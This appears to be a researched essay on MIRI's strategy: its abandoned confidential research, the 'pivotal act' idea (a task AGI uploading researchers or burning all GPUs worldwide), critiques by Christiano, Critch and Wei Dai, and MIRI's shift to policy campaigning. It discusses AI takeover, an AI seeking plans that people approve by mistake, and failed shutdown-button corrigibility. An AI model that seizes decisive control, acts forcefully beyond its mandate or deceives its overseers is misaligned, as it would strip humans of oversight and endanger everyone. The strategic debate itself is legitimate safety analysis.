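If the first explanation is right, a better team could take up the same theory and succeed, but if the third is right, that team would be wasting its time. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a few of them stayed to try to rescue the research. Others moved to different experiments or left MIRI.

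MIRI gave up the programme partly because progress was too slow. Soares wrote that the field was working to a deadline, so it was better to drop a sufficiently slow project and look for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI. By "failed" he therefore meant too slow for the time he thought was left. The same progress might have justified carrying on if he had expected AGI in 2100. He did not conclude that other researchers had been right to work on neural networks, since MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen.

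### Agent foundations continued

In December 2020, MIRI said it was scaling back the newer research programme, which it had run in parallel with its agent-foundations research since 2017. Readers sometimes take this announcement as the end of the agent-foundations research, an easy mistake because both programmes looked for basic theory and Soares described them as attacking the same sort of problem from different angles.

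The announcement named two pieces of mathematical work as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI (2024) reported that it reduced its ambitions for alignment research more generally in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its whole strategy.

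### Judging research that nobody can read

MIRI's admission of failure is credible, because it was telling its own donors that its largest project had not worked and had no obvious motive to make this up. Outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations for the failure is right, because they cannot examine the theory, the code or the experiments. The failure is also weak evidence about whether an alternative to gradient descent is possible, since the project involved only part of a small institute for about four years.

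Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy did more good than harm. It was meant to keep MIRI's insights from speeding up AI, a risk that mattered mainly if the research succeeded, but it made recruits, donors and critics harder to reach whether or not the research succeeded. Researchers may well have thought more freely in private, but the only evidence is their own reports. Secrecy also prevents others who want to try something similar from learning from MIRI's mistakes.

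In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee speaking personally described a "research push of 2020/2021" as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't fit the end of this programme well, so the employee may have meant whatever MIRI tried next. Another participant had asked for a list of projects and what each had cost, even if MIRI had to leave out the dangerous details. The same request would be reasonable for the work of 2017 to 2020.

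By Mintzberg and Waters's three conditions, the programme was a fairly deliberate strategy. MIRI's intentions were precise about staff and money and clear about the direction of the research, though they could not specify in advance what the research would discover. The leaders clearly held these intentions, but it is less certain how far everyone else did, because MIRI encouraged its researchers to form their own views of the problem, and the mathematicians in particular followed their own.

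The programme did not meet the third condition, that events turn out exactly as intended. No competitor or government obstructed it, and the pandemic seems mainly to have added expense. MIRI hired the engineers, paid for the work and kept it confidential, much as it had said it would, but did not make the discoveries it sought. Since Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, this strategy was realized even though it failed. Calling it "unrealized" would group it with the Singularity Institute's early plan to build a Friendly AI, on which staff had spent little of their time.

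## What was a pivotal act, and what became of the idea?

Even if MIRI's confidential research had succeeded, and a careful group had used it to build an AGI it understood and could direct, other developers could still have built one that nobody could direct. MIRI's leaders therefore thought that the first aligned AGI had to perform a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent this.

### A deliberately strict term

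The term comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote many reference articles about alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, this means actions that secure a good outcome from AGI or make one far more likely. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good outcomes.

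Yudkowsky compared AI research to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, the red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, and the black aces are ones that turn out badly. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. An action that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal either.

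Yudkowsky kept the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it. If a funder offers grants for AI safety, researchers will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on self-driving trucks and unemployment. They can then argue that unemployment might make countries more hostile to each other, which might make an AI arms race harder to prevent. The definition also excludes AI that is safe only because it is useless. One of his examples is an AI that nobody knows how to save the world with, because it is so confined that it can only prove preselected theorems, and a computer checks each proof and then throws it away.

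A drawback of this strictness is that it directs attention to single large actions. Ten measures that each improved the odds by a few percentage points might together matter as much as one pivotal act, but none would qualify as one.

According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the Arbital article dates from 2015, but the term spread widely only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Most people then seem to have picked it up from context without reading the article. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka complained that people often take the term to mean taking over the world.

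### From a sovereign to a task AGI

The Singularity Institute had earlier planned a sovereign AI, which would decide for itself what was good for humanity. By 2015, Yudkowsky was recommending a more limited system, a task AGI, for the first attempt. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this as an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. If its operators ask for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops, instead of covering the universe in pink cars to be sure of a high score.

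Such a system might be easier to make safe because it can ask its operators questions before and during a job, and it needs no more power than the job requires. Its makers also have less to explain to it. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may be much easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky thought the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

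The main drawback of a task AGI is that it tempts its operators to misuse their power. They have special power over it for as long as they use it, whereas the builders of a sovereign have such power mainly during development. A task AGI therefore depends much more on who its operators are.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky below the Arbital article, Christiano doubted that waiting for human orders made an AI much safer. He imagined a task AGI that usually acts on its prediction of what its operators would order and only occasionally asks them. If the version that waits for orders is safe, he argued, this faster one can fail catastrophically only by predicting badly, and even a mediocre system would correctly predict that its operators would not order their own deaths. He added that a system that had to consult people about every important decision would soon fall behind its competitors.

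Yudkowsky answered that predicting everything people want is much harder than, for example, making a burrito with as few side effects as possible and asking about any large ones. He also expected a powerful system to search for proposals that people would approve by mistake, in which case it could predict their approval perfectly and still kill them. He was less certain than his slogans suggest that a task AGI would be much easier to build than a sovereign. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that a sovereign would be much harder, but he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, which would make a sovereign only about 1 percent harder.

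In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a related rule for how capable the first AGI should be. He held that it should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world. He judged a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look. For example, designers might let the AI routinely search for strategies within one field, but require permission for each search across all fields at once.

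Yudkowsky was interested in systems that would know a great deal about matter and very little about people. This helps explain why the standard examples of pivotal acts sound so much like weapons. An AI that ran a seemingly peaceful campaign to persuade every government to stop AI research would need to understand and influence human minds extremely well.

### Fast researchers and burning chips

One of Arbital's examples is uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running an accurate simulation of it on a computer. A task AGI that knew little about minds might still design the scanner. Its operators could then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, so each would live through about 27 years in a single day. The researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they could work on it for decades or centuries while little time passed for everyone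 else, which is why Yudkowsky counted uploading as pivotal.

The better-known example comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. In this example, an AGI would design microscopic machines that spread around the world and burn all the GPUs. Yudkowsky used it to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act. He wrote that he did not advocate the plan, because finding every GPU would require the AI to operate in a very complicated environment, which would make it needlessly hard to align.

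Yudkowsky also had a tactical reason for choosing this example. Every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for respectable discussion, so he picked one he could truthfully deny supporting. Wei Dai says Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and kept it secret. This makes the proposal hard to assess, because critics can attack only the example, and the proposal's defenders can always reply that the example was never the plan.

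### MIRI's eight steps

In December 2017, in the same fundraising appeal that announced its hiring plans, MIRI placed the pivotal act within a longer scenario. Its staff started from the outcome they wanted, asked what was the likeliest way for it to come about, and repeated the question until they reached something that people could work on at the time. Each of the resulting steps depends on the one after it:

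1. **A good long-run future.** Humanity works out what the best future would be for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
2. **A stable period.** People have enough time to do this without rushing into a mistake they cannot undo.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** Nobody is any longer in a position to cause a catastrophe by building unaligned AGI.
4. **A protective technology.** Some new technology makes it possible to end the danger.
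5. **Task AGI.** AGI systems develop this technology by automating a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** The developers align their system and give it no more abilities than those tasks need.
7. **A capable and careful project.** The developers are far enough ahead to spend time on safety, and they understand what each part of their system is doing.
8. **Designs that people can align.** Leading researchers deliberately steer AGI development toward such designs well in advance.

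MIRI considered a project suitable for the seventh step, or "strategically adequate," if it met seven conditions. The project needed strong security, enough resources, and the ability to keep its research from leaking. Its leaders had to be trustworthy and committed to the common good. It also had to give alignment very high priority and have what Yudkowsky called a security mindset, the habit of looking for hidden assumptions that could make a system fail. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all seven.

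Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, later explained two of these conditions in the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Trustworthy command meant, among other things, that everyone in the chain of command understood how dangerous and difficult alignment was, and that managers without technical expertise could not stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or ending the project. Commitment to the common good covered both people alive today and the distant future, and it required enough humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good.

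These are demanding conditions for a company with investors, or for a government department. MIRI offered almost no explanation of how such a project would start. Bensinger said that some of the subject was sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it was comfortable publishing. In 2022 it released, largely unedited, a fuller draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017.

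Bensinger's post also corrected a misreading of "minimal aligned AGI". At least two people had taken it to mean a minimally aligned AGI, as if developers could do minimal safety work so long as they kept the system weak. MIRI meant that developers should work extremely hard on safety and also leave out every ability the system did not need, since each one adds difficulty and another way to fail. When a reader asked whether developers could run an imperfect design at a scale where they expected it to behave, Bensinger answered that they were probably in a really bad state if they had to rely much on that, and that a good design should also fail safely if the system turned out much more intelligent than planned.

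### Whose plan was it?

At least two other people had read the eight steps as MIRI's plan for itself. Bensinger said the steps described the course of events that would least surprise MIRI if things went well. MIRI was working on the eighth step by trying to understand which kinds of AGI people could align, and was not trying to develop an AGI.

Most of the list was therefore not MIRI's intended strategy. MIRI intended to do research that might help someone choose a safer design. It hoped that a strategically adequate project would appear and act on the results, but it did not commit to founding one. Under the old sovereign plan, MIRI was to be the actor itself. The 2017 scenario had a clear aim and a fairly clear means, but it did not specify who would carry it out.

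The scenario was also conditional, because MIRI asked how a good outcome would most plausibly come about if one did. The list of eight steps therefore does not show how hopeful MIRI was. If, for illustration, the eight steps had a 3 percent chance of success and all other routes together had 2 percent, the eight steps would be the most likely path to success, but failure would still be by far the most likely outcome.

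Bensinger's clarification is good evidence of MIRI's official position, but it does not fully establish what people at the institute had in mind. Jessica Taylor recalled discussions there about using AGI for uploading or advanced nanotechnology. People there dismissed weaker kinds of nanotechnology as insufficient because they thought a pivotal act required an aligned task AGI. Another participant in the 2025 discussion, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, remembered thinking that the field needed concepts people could use to build a minimal AGI to shut down AI research once AGI was close. Habryka could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build such a system itself, but he did not find it likely.

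The date of the change from sovereign to task AGI is uncertain too. The AI-generated timeline in that discussion puts it in 2014 or 2015, while one participant remembered 2016. The date of the Arbital article on pivotal acts supports the earlier estimate. A reader of Bensinger's post complained that MIRI had never explained the change. That is a little unfair, because the Arbital article on task AGI gives reasons for preferring task AGI, though it does not say what changed Yudkowsky's mind.

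### Does the world need a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky stated his case in several numbered points of *AGI Ruin*. Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, had already summarized a similar argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which he said he had heard from dozens of people. Together they amount to this:

1. An unaligned AGI could kill everyone.
2. Soon after one group can build an AGI, others will be able to, and one of them will build it unaligned.
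3. Voluntary restraint and regulation will not stop all of them in time.
4. Nothing that a weak and obviously safe AI could do will stop them either.
5. Therefore, a group that has an aligned AGI before the others do should use it to stop them.

Critch and Christiano both accepted that AGI could kill everyone, and Christiano thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity. The dispute is about the rest of the argument.

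**How quickly others catch up.** Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, about five others would be able to as well. Critch agreed that somebody would eventually build an unsafe AGI if the world let every project continue. One of his readers, however, did not see why the first safe AGI could not simply protect people. The reader suggested that it might supply vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers, help rivals reach agreements, and gain influence peacefully by being better at business and research. The same reader later admitted that a less careful project might overtake a careful one, which spends time on safety.

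Christiano's main disagreement was about how suddenly the leader would pull ahead. According to Taylor, people at MIRI expected such a large jump in ability that a task AGI could be far less efficient than possible and still outdo all its competitors. Christiano expected a more gradual rise, with many slightly weaker systems already in use when the first really dangerous one appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger without any single decisive action, by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned system would need for explosive growth.

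In the same post he agreed with Yudkowsky that there might be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious, and that the world might respond badly even if there was one, so his view did not rest on trust in governments. His alternative relies on gradual progress, which helps only if AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes too dangerous to use.

Experience so far favors Christiano, though not decisively. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one participant pointed out that no sharp jump had occurred, even though AI companies already used AI heavily in their own research. Another found this unsurprising because people still had to supervise that research closely, and thought a jump could come once they didn't have to. Christiano has become less confident. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first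 doubles in one year. A participant who had recently spoken to him reported that he now gave this a 40 percent chance.

**Whether politics could work.** Critch thought the argument wrongly assumed that an AI company would have to do everything itself. Before it had an AGI, the company would probably have other surprising systems, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted such systems were possible. Those outsiders could then help with regulation.

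One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". On this view, people who favored pivotal acts had considered regulation, but they expected to fail at persuading bodies such as the United Nations and wanted something that would work anyway. Another reader suspected that the libertarian background of some of the field's founders had made them underrate governments. The prediction that persuasion would fail was a political one, made mostly by people whose expertise was in mathematics and computing. Neither side had much evidence in 2022, since no one had yet tried very hard to persuade governments to stop AGI development.

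Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that a weak AI could not perform one. He reasoned that if stopping every other project took only modest abilities, people could do it now without waiting for AGI. He also argued that developers could not teach a system the necessary skills through millions of harmless practice runs, as they might for a game, because people would notice a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs. He held that people could not make a dangerous system safe by checking its plan first, since a plan they fully understood would come from an AI much weaker than they were.

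The point about checking is the least convincing of these. People can often verify an answer they could not have found, as they do with long mathematical proofs. A plan that has to work in the physical world is harder to check, but this may be more because checking takes time than because it is impossible in principle. A defender of Yudkowsky in the 2026 discussion thought that people could probably understand a design for GPU-burning machines, but might need months or years. If that is right, whether they can check the plan in time depends on how long a lead the project has.

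### Critch on the cost of planning such an act

Planning a pivotal act might be a bad idea for an AI company even if all the premises were true. Most of Critch's objections concern how this intention would affect the company and its rivals long before the company had an AGI.

He asked readers to imagine an organization that planned to shut down every other AGI project by force. This included hacking competitors' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running AI-written media campaigns against them, and issuing threats. The organization would need employees who were comfortable with such methods. Other institutions would distrust these employees, who would also come to distrust one another as the staff grew. If the team ever obtained the technology it wanted, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere, and might act rashly.

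A plan to end the race to AGI could also make it worse. If rivals learned from a competitor's former employees that it planned to destroy their equipment, they would fear for their own safety, try to get to AGI first, and take more risks.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones to do it. He also wanted people to stop joking about it. At gatherings of effective altruists, he had heard people say that some company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had an AGI. Some withdrew the remark when he pressed them, but at least a dozen had meant it.

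Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quoted and agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal act is both weak and safe. But unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded that no single institution should attempt one. He thought many states and companies could instead each make part of a large change, which he called a pivotal process. For example, he imagined much better security across the internet, together with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers running rogue AI.

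Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen to say "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things were. Other readers found practical problems. One thought such a pulse might need an explosive, so the network would in effect be firing missiles at suspicious computers, possibly in Russia or China and possibly by mistake.

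Yudkowsky was right about the example, which would require an enormous surveillance system. But his reply does not answer Critch's point about intentions. A treaty that many governments negotiate in public may be as intrusive as a secret project, but it gives rival companies less reason to panic because they can see it coming and argue about its terms.

### Wei Dai on what happens the day after

Wei Dai objected in 2025 that burning the GPUs would not even achieve its purpose, because the race would start again the next day, with everyone building new chips. He thought Yudkowsky's secret task probably had similar problems, and that nobody had named a good task for the AI to do. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, repeats the objection and adds that the proposal focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power.

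If the AGI kept destroying chips for as long as necessary, the project would be deciding indefinitely, and by force, what everyone else could build, which is close to being a world government. Every state would have reason to regard it as an enemy, so the AGI would also have to protect its operators, and its task would no longer be very limited.

A better reply is that a pivotal act doesn't have to be permanent. Arbital describes preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily" as the nicer case. If the world needed a year to replace its chips, fifty uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would each have 10,000 subjective years to solve alignment. This answers the objection in theory, but it requires combining two of the most difficult feats anyone has proposed, and the researchers would need some protected chips to run on.

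The participant who had moved to the Bay Area in 2015 gave a more limited defense of the plan, saying that it might be right to go ahead, "including 'burn all the GPUs' or similar", if somebody really had a solution, had checked it several times and had worked out a sane way to govern its use. Wei Dai asked how a small team that relied on speed and secrecy could govern it sanely, and whether anyone had written down a way to do so. He thought it lucky that MIRI's ideas for a safe AI were far from working, because he believed that if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have run a high risk of destroying the world. The other participant agreed that task AGI was a bad plan in practice because it was so difficult, and thought that no one should build AGI.

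### What became of it

By 2022 Yudkowsky still held that a pivotal act was necessary, but he no longer saw a workable way to align an AI that could perform one. In *AGI Ruin*, he said he would accept an AGI that could do the job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he did not think the field was on course to achieve even that. He thought a sovereign was too complicated to get right on the first attempt. A task AGI seemed to him somewhat less hopeless, but it had to accept correction from people, and MIRI had failed to solve even its toy version of that problem, the agent with a shutdown button. The 2017 scenario therefore lacked both a strategically adequate project and an alignment method for that project to use.

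MIRI nevertheless kept recommending the idea to others for a time. After *AGI Ruin* appeared, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, advised frontier AI companies to aim for whichever sufficient act was easiest to align. The employee also wrote that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment. A reader objected that a pivotal act requires extremely good judgment, and that people who chose to push AI forward had already shown poor judgment.

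The companies did not take up the idea, at least in public. Critch wrote in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to espouse it, and that he was relieved. Habryka, who considers the whole undertaking terribly reckless, has said that if a race leaves a leading company no choice but to build AGI, he would like it to attempt something from Arbital's list.

In 2025 Habryka applied the term to an international ban on advanced AI, for which MIRI now campaigns, describing it as a pivotal act that the institute was still working on. The definition allows this because it never mentioned AGI, and Arbital's list of possible acts includes making people much more intelligent, which might be possible without AGI. But Arbital rates a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as only a borderline case, and an agreement among existing states would presumably be weaker.

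Yudkowsky gave a further reason for doubt in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that if every powerful group held back, this would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. A ban therefore has to provide time for something else. Habryka suggested that it might be followed by a programme to increase human intelligence, which would give the world better researchers before it tried again. This version keeps the aim of the 2017 scenario, which was to end the acute risk period and then decide the future without haste. But it relies on a treaty between governments, whereas MIRI had once hoped that a single careful project would achieve this aim with an AGI.

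## Why did MIRI turn from research to policy and public campaigning?

MIRI gave up its confidential research at the end of 2020 with no plan to replace it, and took more than two years to settle on one. The new plan was to seek an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. This relies on governments, which MIRI's leaders had long expected to handle the problem badly.

### Two years without a main project

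In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described 2021 and 2022 as a time of looking for more promising plans. It continued its older research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. It also helped set up a shared office for other groups working on AI risk, such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies alignment by running experiments on machine learning systems. MIRI's spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest figure it reports for 2019 to 2023.

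The search did not go well. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He hoped for what he called a miracle, meaning that some part of his picture of the problem would prove wrong in a helpful way. He had a few ideas for machine learning experiments, but they needed a sizable, trustworthy team that would keep the results secret, and he knew of none.

### "Death with Dignity"

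On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to die with slightly more dignity. By dignity he meant any improvement in the odds of survival.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds. The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to about 2 percent therefore adds as much dignity as raising it from 50 percent to 67 percent. He meant the measure for people stuck in a single, nearly hopeless world, where someone who expects every project to fail can still see that one is worth three units and another four. It would be a strange way to compare efforts in two different worlds,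 since going from 50 to 67 percent adds 17 percentage points and going from 1 to 2 percent adds only one.

Much of the post was practical advice. Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume something hopeful merely because all would be lost without it. In his experience, people who do this once go on doing it, and end up making plans for a world that does not exist. He also told readers not to lie to keep up morale, and not to break ordinary ethical rules out of desperation, because no extreme act would save the world. He now favored speaking plainly, because trying for some time to avoid panicking people hadn't helped.

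The post's date and its ending, which half pretended the post was a joke, left some readers unsure whether MIRI had given up. MIRI had not given up, and the title was the joke, since MIRI had adopted no such strategy. Its staff were also not all as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

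The post affected people in opposite ways. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two of three friends not to work on AI safety. Another reader said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. According to *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, many people in the community thought the post was bad.

One reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but not his name for it, which reminded the writer of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. The writer preferred a term from card games, where "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly. The player works out what they are and plays as if one of them will come. Commenters objected that card players know what is in the deck, while people trying to prevent extinction might wrongly believe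 they have found the only way to do it. They might then do something reckless, and might ruin other chances they had not noticed.

Yudkowsky's advice to speak plainly mattered most to what MIRI did next. By spring 2022, he and Soares had come to think that humanity's chances would improve if people discussed the danger more honestly. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than half a year later, so MIRI's public bluntness cannot have been only a response to it.

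### What changed in 2023

MIRI said in the January 2024 update that it had changed its strategy mainly because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading people.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. These staff now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. MIRI polled its researchers in the fall of 2023, and most answered. Their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52. In 2017, MIRI's researchers had thought there was a good chance that nobody would build AGI by 2035.

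MIRI's hope of persuading people came largely from the response to Yudkowsky. In February 2023 he gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March *TIME* published his article *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough*. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, enforced by international agreement. Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by how reasonably people without a technical background reacted.

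One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, described the article as a call for governments to commit themselves to military strikes on countries that allowed powerful AI, including nuclear-armed ones, and thought it was time for the movement to heed its own warnings against such reasoning. Yudkowsky could answer that only those who would have stopped anyway would obey an unenforced moratorium. But military enforcement itself risks a catastrophic war, so the proposal's appeal depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is without it.

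MIRI also pointed to warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and to a one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and public figures signed in 2023. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

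The statement is good evidence that influential people had become willing to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would support a halt. It proposed no policy, and the companies whose leaders signed it went on building more powerful models.

### The plan of January 2024

MIRI set itself three objectives, and expected to give the first two a higher priority than research:

1. **Policy.** Make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands.
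2. **Communications.** Explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
3. **Research.** Continue some alignment research, along with research that helps the other two objectives.

If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. Much as Wei Dai had proposed, they wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

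MIRI called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but said that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The case for the turn therefore depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment, which several readers questioned when the update appeared on LessWrong. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and argued that their failure therefore showed little. This reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether, the medium in which they thought light traveled, before Einstein produced a theory that did not need it. Another worried that MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else if alignment seemed to make progress, even if the progress was not real. A defender of the plan replied that MIRI should say what it believed,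 but admitted to being much less eager for government intervention if alignment could be solved in time.

The notes to the update include a dissent signed "Lisa", almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research. She agreed that MIRI could help with a short-term push for regulation, but thought its greater advantage in the medium and long term was in research. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at the AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years. MIRI partly took this advice. Stewart reported that it was starting a team for technical research on AI governance, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first two members.

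### Why campaign in 2024 and not in 2013?

In both 2013 and 2024, MIRI looked for work that others were not doing well. When it cut back its outreach in 2013, it doubted that more would do much good, and it thought that FHI and the new Cambridge institute could do it with more prestige. The response to the *TIME* article removed much of that doubt. MIRI's lack of prestige mattered less by 2024 because it wanted to do a different kind of outreach. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI wrote that many organizations were already building coalitions and making compromises, and that many of the people in them agreed with MIRI privately but softened the message in public. It saw a gap for someone who would be candid.

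MIRI's view of research changed more. In 2013 it chose to work on mathematics because it was unusually good at the subject and nobody else was going to do the work. In 2024 Thiergart still argued that research was what MIRI did best. MIRI's leaders could agree and still turn to policy, because they no longer believed that the research would be finished in time.

The campaign's methods include essays, talks and books, as did those of the community-building of 2006 to 2012. In that earlier period, the institute wanted recruits, donors and clearer thinkers for its work on Friendly AI. MIRI says that most of its past outreach was to people who might do relevant technical work. It now wants to change the law, and for that it needs policymakers, their advisers and voters.

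Events were at most part of the reason for the change. MIRI had lost faith in its main research two years before ChatGPT, so the events of 2023 determined what replaced the old strategy but did not end it. Even then, MIRI could have followed Thiergart's advice more fully, paid for other people's research or closed.

The order of events suggests that MIRI's strategy began to form before anyone had chosen it. Yudkowsky's interview, article and TED talk all came in the first half of 2023. The response surprised MIRI, which then began hiring and published its strategy in January 2024. In Mintzberg's terms, an emergent pattern became a deliberate strategy. MIRI may have planned more of the publicity than its account suggests, but the account is recent, and an organization that wanted to look farsighted would be unlikely to stress its surprise.

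With the new plan, MIRI also partly conceded the point to Karnofsky and Critch, who had both put more hope in governments than it had. MIRI admitted that until recently it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI.

### Teams, tone and a daily news service

In its communications strategy, MIRI stated its goal as "Shut it Down". It feared that the usual bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise unless policymakers understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics. MIRI answered that it wanted to shatter the window, and it accepted that some people would stop inviting it as a result.

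Most of what MIRI said it would produce now exists:

| Intention in 2024 | Position by the middle of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A short, powerful book for general readers | Yudkowsky and Soares published one in September 2025 |
| A detailed online reference to go with it | MIRI released a long online supplement |
| A new website that makes the basic case | The site now opens with a statement of the problem |
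| Public faces other than Yudkowsky | Soares and Bourgon make most of the appearances |
| No investment in protests | MIRI advertises a march that others organize |

The shift started slowly. At the end of 2024, a member of the communications team acknowledged that MIRI's public output that year had been quite small because the staff were busy building the new teams. A year later, the communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

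MIRI's message has broadened since then. *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily AI news and commentary service. It covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will then consider the risk of extinction. This is a more conventional way to attract an audience than the "full unvarnished message" of 2024, though MIRI has not softened what it says about extinction.

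### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. MIRI announced in October 2025 that the *New Yorker* had put the book on a list of the year's best so far.

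Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. She mainly objected that they had reached the same conclusions about a completely different technology. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined programs that people wrote by hand, whereas today's models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. If it is hard to align a machine that people build from parts they understand, it must be harder to align one that they grow and do not understand.

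The reply explains why the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed, but it doesn't fully answer Collier's point. Neural networks are harder to inspect than handwritten programs, but they also begin with much more knowledge of what people want. Which of these matters more depends on how networks behave, so an argument about every possible kind of AI cannot settle it.

The book's effect is unclear. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had found it valuable and that its own conversations with policymakers had become more productive, but said it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

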